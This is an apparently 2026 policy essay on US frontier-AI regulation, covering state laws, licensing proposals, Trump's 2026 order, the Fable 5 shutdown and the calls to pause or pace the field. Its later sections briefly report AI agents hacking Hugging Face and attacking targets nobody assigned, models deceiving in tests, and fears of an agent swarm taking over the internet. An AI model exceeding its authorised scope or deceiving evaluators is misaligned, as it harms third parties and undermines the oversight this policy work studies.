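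| Specific whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty (first, later violations) | 10%, 30% of computing cost | $1 million each | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million | $1 million, $3 million |

The Illinois audit is narrower than the one in SB 1047. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that companies must have auditors confirm that they comply with their own standards. California's auditors would also have had to assess whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the requirement that had worried Anthropic. An Illinois auditor can find that a company broke a promise to withhold dangerous models, but has no obvious basis for objecting if the company never made such a promise.

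### Did lobbying hollow out the bills?

Many supporters of SB 1047 attributed its veto to industry influence. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". The NYU centre similarly says that negotiators in New York quietly removed the audits after months of heavy industry influence. The match between Anthropic's requests and SB 53 also looks like evidence of lobbying.

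But Anthropic had wanted a stronger law than SB 53 in one respect. In its August 2024 letter, it warned that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. It therefore thought it important to add tougher incentives, such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 can punish a company for ignoring its plan, but not for writing a weak one. OpenAI had asked for federal rules instead of state ones, but California, New York and Illinois all passed laws of their own.

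Alternatively, legislators may have learned from the evidence and compromised on laws that could pass. The compromise is clear in SB 53, which includes the whistleblower protection, public reporting and plan for a computing cluster that Lofgren and Eshoo had praised in SB 1047 while opposing the bill. thezvi, who supported SB 1047, had described its safeguards in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* as mostly a matter of having a policy, disclosing it and following it. If that description is fair, most of the bill survived in SB 53.

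The evidence does less to explain why the stricter provisions disappeared. The governor's experts had warned that transparency is often insufficient without outside verification, but SB 53 only requires companies to describe how they use third parties. The signs of danger were also stronger when Newsom signed SB 53 than when he vetoed the stricter bill, so any surprise about AI capabilities should have made the law stricter.

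The best explanation is that both governors wanted a lighter law and could insist on one, Newsom by vetoing a bill and Hochul by making her signature conditional. Industry pressure probably influenced them, particularly in New York, but neither Newsom's message nor the companies' letters can show how much.

According to the NYU centre, the technology lobby fought Illinois's SB 315 fiercely, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the fight. The audits became law, which suggests that their passage depended partly on how united the industry was. Yet Illinois did not restore the ban, so a company whose plan allows it to release the virus-making model could do so without breaking any of the three laws, as long as it followed the plan and made the required disclosures.

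## Federal licensing and pre-release review in the United States

California, New York and Illinois leave the decision to release a model with its developer. Under a licensing system, the developer would need a government agency's permission first. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed such a system on 16 May 2023, six months after his company released ChatGPT. He told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them.

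Altman thought training compute would be the easiest way to decide who needed a licence, but he preferred a test of what a model could do. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, wanted Congress to regulate risky uses instead. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was wary of a new agency because industries tend to capture the agencies that regulate them, and he preferred to let people sue AI companies.

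Four months later, Hawley and the subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, published a short framework that included both ideas. An independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, and people harmed by AI could sue companies. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, backed licensing at a hearing a few days later.

Testimony and an outline by two senators rank with speeches as the weakest form of support, short of official endorsement. President Biden's executive order that October asked developers for reports but did not require licences.

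### How a licence would work

Take again the developer whose $150 million model can help a student make a dangerous virus. A full licensing system might go like this:

1. Before training, the developer registers the planned model and explains how it will manage the risks and protect the weights.
2. It trains the model, tests it, and reports the virus problem to the agency.
3. The agency's staff or outside auditors repeat the important tests.
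4. The agency approves the release, approves it on conditions (for instance, a filter that blocks certain biology questions), or refuses.
5. After release, the developer reports incidents, and the agency can suspend the licence if the safeguards fail.

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework included registration, testing before release, audits and incident reports. It did not specify how bad a test result had to be for the agency to refuse a license, which is the hardest question in the design.

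Under SB 1047, California would have had to go to court to stop a developer from releasing a model. Under a licensing system, the developer has to wait for officials to approve the release, so a slow agency delays safe models as well as dangerous ones.

### Incumbents, open models and expertise

Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted licensing because it would keep competitors out. A large company can easily pay for the lawyers and testers an application requires, and its engineers would probably help write the tests. Altman replied that the rule should apply only to the most capable models and spare start-ups. That would work at first, since any company that can spend $150 million on training can afford an application. But as training becomes more efficient, a small company with a modest budget may train a model capable enough to require a license. The agency would then have to either burden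 the company or let a capable model through unexamined.

Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, had a different complaint. An agency can suspend a company's online service, but it can't recall copies from thousands of private computers, so it would probably demand much more evidence before approving an open release and might never be satisfied. Blumenthal and Hawley had written to Meta in June 2023 about the leak of its LLaMA model, which gave these developers some reason to worry. Supporters of licensing reply that a check before release is most useful when nobody can undo the release. They seem right about the few open models near the frontier. Restricting open releases would also hinder outside researchers, who can study an open model in ways that a company's online service doesn't allow.

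The objection about expertise has held up best. In 2023 no federal agency had much experience testing frontier models. Supporters expected a new agency to hire specialists and begin with a handful of models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department now evaluates models under agreements with developers, but the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, an analysis from the summer of 2026, describes it as underfunded and without a confirmed director. An agency in that condition would either delay every application or approve models it had barely examined.

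American licensing could also face a constitutional challenge, because requiring permission to publish is a prior restraint on speech. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censorship systems to have short deadlines and prompt review by a judge, so a licensing law with both might survive.

### Altman's second hearing

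Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, this time to the Senate Commerce Committee. When its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, asked about a heavy-handed system of prior government approval for AI, Altman said it would be "disastrous". He also said that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of it going too far.

Altman did reverse his position, though by a little less than the two quotations suggest when read side by side. Cruz asked about prior approval of AI in general, while the licence Altman proposed in 2023 would have applied only above a high level of capability. But Altman did not ask for that narrower licence at the second hearing. OpenAI had already told the White House in March 2025 that it wanted a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state laws.

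The hear titles show the change in framing, from "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence" to "Winning the AI Race". The change of government explains much of this shift, since different committees under different parties held the two hearings. But licensing had already faded while Democrats still controlled the Senate. In May 2024, a bipartisan group led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, published a long plan for AI legislation that did not call for a licensing agency. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

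In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill for compulsory AI testing. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes its main provision, an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. As introduced, the bill would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part, but the department would not issue licences. This form of pre-release review is weaker than what the senators had proposed in 2023.

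### Mythos and the cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. In "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), Epoch AI put its ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of the trend, although the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Mythos therefore meets the main condition for a capability surprise, which is beating a measured expectation.

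In response, staff in the Trump administration, which had opposed new rules for AI developers, drafted an order on government access to advanced models before release. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, officials feared that criminals or foreign governments could use models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against critical infrastructure. Some wanted to go further, and the Washington Examiner opinion piece *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) complained that officials had talked of regulating AI "like an FDA drug", which would mean requiring approval before sale.

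President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled the signing hours beforehand. WIRED's sources said that AI companies and David Sacks, a technology investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, had objected to the draft's 90-day window for government access as too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) mentions reports that Sacks and other technology leaders had telephoned the president.

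Trump gave a broader reason, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Most of the evidence about Sacks comes from unnamed officials, but several outlets agree on his role, and the one large change to the text matches the complaint about length.

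Within two weeks, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, revived the order with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped their case by warning that models would only become more powerful, so the White House could not put off an order forever. Bessent also planned talks with China about a similar framework, but they were on hold until the administration settled its own policy. Trump approved the revised text on the night of 1 June and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

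Opposition narrowed the order only slightly. BGR found only two notable differences from the May draft: the government's window fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary joined the officials to be consulted. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, likewise called the text nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May.

A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* also credits Sacks with making the review voluntary when others wanted it to be mandatory, and says that he and Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, pushed for a clause against licensing. If so, he probably won those arguments before 21 May, because the review was already voluntary in the cancelled draft. The cancellation itself gained the industry 60 days. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the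 battle over delay but "lost the war".

### Thirty days before what?

Reports disagreed about what Trump had signed. WIRED reported that the government would get access to the most advanced models 30 days before their public release, while Axios reported that the order did not compel companies to share anything. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), shows that Axios was right about compulsion and that WIRED was wrong to count the 30 days from public release.

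Section 3 of the order gives agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework". A developer that joins can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for "up to 30 days" before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and officials choose together. The partners get early access to help them strengthen critical infrastructure. The order sets no waiting period before public release and gives officials no power to delay or refuse a release.

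| | Licensing, as proposed in 2023 | Cancelled draft, May 2026 | Order signed 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Government access before trusted partners | Not specified | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Can officials refuse a release? | Yes, by withholding a licence | No | No |
| Legal form | A statute, which Congress never passed | An order, which Trump never signed | An order, which a president can revoke |

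A company could give the government access while it finished its own tests, and so lose little or no time. The order would also miss the virus-making model unless that model was also excellent at hacking, because the test covers only cyber capabilities. The order regulates by capability rather than compute, as Altman wanted in 2023, but developers can't read the standard.

Others thought the order was too weak. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, doubted that companies would do the right thing voluntarily, and Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans", according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*.

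### The shutdown of Fable 5

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The clause limits only the powers that agencies get from that section, so they can still use powers they already had. The Commerce Department used one of those existing powers ten days later.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards meant to stop it from helping with certain hacking tasks. On 12 June the department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a restricted sister model, Mythos 5. It reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

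According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic said other models on the market could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The Atlantic Council also quotes an anonymous White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The government did not publicly disclose a specific threat. It let Anthropic restore Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days, once the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with officials on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

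OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, and that officials contradicted their own order. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued much the same on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, calling the arrangement an involuntary preapproval regime. The two think tanks have a good case about practice, since OpenAI waited for permission and had just seen what happened to a competitor. But legally there was no licence to apply for, and two incidents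 in one summer don't prove that every later model needed approval. The contradiction is also less clear than the Center suggests, because section 3(c) is narrowly worded.

In 2023 critics of licensing worried that companies would capture the regulator, but by 2026 many worried more about the president's power over the companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a government able to block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions, and that a reasonable request about hacking might later become a demand about speech. The worry had some basis, since Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March.

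The Atlantic Council proposed published criteria for restricting a model, a written finding of harm sent to Congress within 48 hours, and emergency orders that expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence. Under the proposal, CAISI would evaluate models, and the Commerce Department's export office could act only on CAISI's written findings. Statutory licensing systems ordinarily include such rules, and without them developers had some of the burdens of licensing with almost none of its protections.

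Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but they did not publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who was allowed to read it. On 29 September, Trump also published an accord of voluntary safety commitments, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

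### Congress after the summer

The incidents also revived interest in legislation. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A power to block is weaker than licensing, because a developer can go ahead unless officials object, but it is more than the June order contains.

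Several narrower bills were already before Congress:

- Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's would make large developers publish safety frameworks, and would override state laws on AI development for three years.
- Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.
- Hawley and Blumenthal's would set up the Energy Department's testing programme. They pressed congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported.

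Hawley thought the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and wanted to "put a little more process around it". But Trump dismissed the alarm about AI as a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves and warned about losing America's lead over China.

Supporters of regulation also disagreed, mainly about whether federal law should override state laws. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked senators for binding federal standards and independent audits, but insisted that states keep the right to pass stricter laws. That condition would rule out the override in the Senate draft and in Obernolte and Trahan's bill. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also opposed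 overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak.

By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to advance his own AI safety bill at about the same time, but a Republican objection blocked it. He promised to keep trying, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

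## The six-month pause of 2023 and the slowdown calls of 2026

A pause would stop every developer from training stronger models for a while, regardless of test results, whereas licensing would hold back only individual models that officials found something wrong with. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no government took up the proposal. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown. By early December some of their companies had delayed models by weeks, but there was still no agreement between companies or governments to limit the pace of development.

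### Nothing stronger than GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public language model, on 14 March 2023. In an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the important developers. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

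During the pause, developers could have kept selling and improving their existing models. They and independent experts would have written shared safety rules for advanced AI, and outside auditors would have checked compliance. The institute also wanted lasting measures from legislators, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. These requests got much less attention than the pause, though governments later acted on some of them.

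The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company that month. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* mentions just over 1,000 signatures, about the number in the first days, while the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) gives more than 30,000. Anybody could sign online, so the larger number is better evidence of public support than of expert opinion.

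### What governments did instead

No parliament, government or summit formally endorsed the pause. By contrast, robot personhood got a resolution, and California's ban on unsafe releases passed both chambers. The pause came closest to official support in April 2023, when a dozen MEPs working on the AI Act wrote that they shared some of the pause letter's concerns, though not its more alarmist statements, and asked for a summit of world leaders. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks that spring over privacy concerns, but OpenAI could still train any model it wanted.

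Officials had never started work on the pause, so it did not disappear. They did respond to the alarm in other ways. By September 2023 the Future of Life Institute could point to a stricter draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress, and emergency meetings at the White House, which had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies. Britain was preparing the first AI Safety Summit. The institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* noted with approval that Ursula von der Leyen had referred to a possible risk of extinction in her annual address to the European Parliament.

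In Kingdon's terms, the campaigners helped direct officials' attention to a problem, and officials then turned to solutions other than a pause. Sam Altman proposed one, licensing, to the Senate less than two months after the letter. It is hard to say how much of the attention came from the letter itself, because ChatGPT already had a huge audience and, in May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, left Google so that he could warn about AI freely.

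### Objections to the letter

Some of the angriest critics also distrusted the AI companies. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, whose research the letter cited, replied within days that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and neglected existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and a growing concentration of power. Axios reported a related complaint that the signatories were advertising the technology by exaggerating what it could do.

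Gebru and Bender were right about the letter's main request, because a limit on training stronger models would have done nothing about the ones people were already using. But the letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs, and independent audits could help with present harms as well as future ones. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who signed, was at least as worried about models producing made-up information as about extinction.

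Verification was a bigger practical problem. The institute wanted a verifiable pause but did not explain how anyone would verify it, or how to tell whether a model was "more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size. Training compute was the obvious substitute measure, and outside estimates put GPT-4's at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause, predicted that developers would get around any such definition with models that used fewer parameters more efficiently. Her worry proved justified when DeepSeek trained V3 with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute.

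Supporters of a pause usually reply that training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which governments can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed plan based on this idea. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and verify compliance by tracking the chips. Existing, safe applications would stay available. The plan answers the objection about verification much better than the 2023 letter did, but it needs years of diplomacy between two rivals, whereas the letter asked for an immediate stop.

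Another objection was that if American companies paused and Chinese ones did not, the Americans would lose six months of their lead. Similarly, if only the most safety-minded American companies complied, they would lose ground to their American rivals. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, answered that China already required approval for chatbots, which showed that a government could slow releases if it wanted to. The requirement shows that China is able to slow down, but not that it would have joined a pause on training.

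### Simple, surgical and regulatory pauses

In autumn 2023, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought* summarised an online debate about pausing AI. Every participant thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the letter requesting a six-month pause. Yet the organisers could not find anyone to argue for that pause. Alexander called it a watered-down compromise and said people had signed the letter to show support for something else. He sorted the positions into a simple pause, a surgical pause, a regulatory pause, a total stop and no pause.

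| Proposal | When it starts | When it ends | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | At once | After a fixed time, such as six months | Developers resume where they left off, with better hardware and closer rivals |
| Surgical pause | Just before AI becomes dangerous | When the leader's advantage is nearly used up | Nobody may know when that point is, or how large the lead is |
| Regulatory pause | At once or soon | When a regulator is ready to examine new models | The regulator may block safe models, or a deceptive model may fool it |
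| Total stop | Before dangerous AI exists | No planned end | Cheaper chips and more efficient training make it harder to enforce every year |

A surgical pause is meant to delay AI development when the extra time is most useful. In Alexander's example, Western companies are about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind. The companies should then pause for just under two years, which gives safety researchers as long as possible to study the most advanced models while keeping the West ahead. A single leading company could do this without anyone's agreement, though it could pause for longer with help from governments and competitors.

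David Manheim, a policy researcher, wanted governments to use a regulatory pause to set up an agency like the one that approves medicines, with quick approval for small models and close checks on frontier ones. Development could then resume under its supervision. Alexander expected such an agency to be too cautious, as he thought regulators of nuclear power and housing had been, but wrote that people who fear for the world's survival might reasonably accept that.

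He also explained the argument that a pause could make AI more dangerous. Chips would keep improving while developers were barred from training large models, so when the pause ended, they could make one large jump instead of several small ones. Researchers call this a compute overhang. If the compute used in the largest training runs would otherwise grow four to five times a year, a six-month pause would allow a jump of about two times, whereas GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. A three-year pause would allow a jump of 64 to 125 times. These figures are probably too high, because much of the growth comes from rising budgets, and companies might spend less if they could not train. The objection is therefore weak against the six-month pause proposed in 2023 but fairly strong against a long pause with a fixed end date.

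Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried instead that a pause might never end. Alexander took this seriously. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at around 20%, but thought that without AI, humanity had a more than 50% chance of being dead or in serious decline within a century. He was therefore open to short, well-timed pauses and uneasy about anything longer.

### The verdict after six months

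In September 2023 the institute acknowledged in its newsletter that "a pause never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so OpenAI may have come close to doing what the letter asked simply because it wasn't ready for its next large training run. Several people in Alexander's debate had expected this and thought a six-month pause would be useless for that reason.

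The signatories disagreed about whether the wider debate made up for the failure. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had wanted to make experts' fears known and called the public's reaction "mindblowing". Danielle Allen, a political scientist, was relieved to see officials working on the problem. Marcus complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", and pointed out that no new laws had passed. The technology investor Reid Hoffman, who had not signed, told Axios that the signatories had been "virtue signaling" and had damaged their credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

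By then the organisers were also recommending registration of large computing resources, audits, and licences for deployment, and Aguirre said that Britain's summit was now the best hope of slowing AI down. This was sensible, because officials were already discussing those measures, but it meant that even the pause's sponsors were no longer putting most of their effort into the pause.

In October 2025 the institute again called for a stop, in a much shorter statement with a narrower target. It proposed prohibiting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Prince Harry. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement set no date for development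 to resume, so in Alexander's scheme it was a total stop that applied only to superintelligence. Governments did not adopt this proposal either.

### The companies change their minds

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down, since every company and country was under pressure not to do so alone, but they did not request a slowdown.

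OpenAI slowed down alone the next month, pausing frontier training efforts and shifting resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its own agents had hacked Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the most serious level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull that August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to follow such rules.

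On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown across the industry. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned that week with a public warning about extinction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two other reasons. Since about that summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

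1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this could break competition law, so they would need governments' help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

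For the third step, he ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

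Amodei distinguished this from the 2023 pause, which he thought had made little sense. The question then, he wrote, was "what would you do with the extra time?" Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Alexander's terms, he was arguing for something like the surgical approach, with a slowdown instead of a complete stop.

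He was probably right about technical research. But the pause proposed in the 2023 letter was also meant to allow time for shared safety rules, audits and oversight, and people could have worked on those without stronger models. More than three years later, the employees who signed the July statement still complained that the world had no tools for slowing frontier AI development.

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Musk, whose company rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right", according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body for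 testing frontier models.

"Pacing" was vague enough for rivals to agree on quickly. Altman said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has met that standard, because nobody can observe how fast it would otherwise have gone.

### Meta, the president and Congress

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous but did not want the industry to regulate itself, especially not under the guidance of the company that was winning.

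Amodei had an interest in a slowdown, because Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and about to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve its lead. This is a reason to distrust the details of his plan more than its purpose, because he was asking for outside evaluators inside his own company, and his public policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a law that would let the government block unsafe models, including Anthropic's.

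President Trump was against any slowdown that might end America's lead. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the race in superintelligence would win outright. He had begun using "superintelligence" for AI in general because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake.

A week later he hosted the signing of the six companies' voluntary accord, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called the one-page text "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while David Sacks treated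 the matter as more or less settled. Amodei later counted the accord as progress on his first step, since it encourages outside evaluation. It sets no limit on pace, so it did nothing for his second step, but it was a text that both he and Zuckerberg could sign.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted to go much further. Their bill of 23 September, described in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), would:

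- ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity;
- ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people, or modifying their own functions;
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules;
- make developers submit plans before starting work and get approval before release, a form of licensing;
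- direct officials to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence.

This proposal combines a regulatory pause for advanced AI with a total stop for superintelligence. The pause has a clear purpose and a condition for ending it, which the 2023 letter lacked, but no deadline. Opponents of the department and supporters of the pause could both prolong the pause by delaying the department's rules. The ban on precursors may also cover more than superintelligence. Some models had already behaved deceptively in tests by 2025, so unless the final text defined deception narrowly, it could outlaw systems that companies were already selling.

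Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own appetite for risk. Even Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had criticised Trump's June order as too weak, praised the sponsors but would not endorse the ban. The bill, like the other AI bills before Congress, will lapse in January unless it passes first.

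### Has AI slowed down?

By December, companies had made the most progress on working with evaluators. Anthropic had given employee-like access to staff at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and OpenAI had made agreements with METR and three other assessors. Evaluators can help verify a promise to slow down, but there was no shared promise to verify. The White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline, but it does not limit what either country may build.

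On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

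Anthropic's own experiment is a wait of only 14 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company had also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the main phase of training, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Staff used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's systems. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart.

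The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed that after six more generations of models, Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then postpone disaster by 84 days. He thought a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors did.

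Even 84 days overstates the delay, as Häggström suspected, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. If each new model lets them work one and a half times as fast as the last, 14 days of work with the old model equals a little over nine days with the new one. The wait would then set them back less than five days per generation, or 28 days over six generations. A 90-day wait would set them back 30 days per generation, or six months in all, about as long as the pause of 2023 would have lasted.

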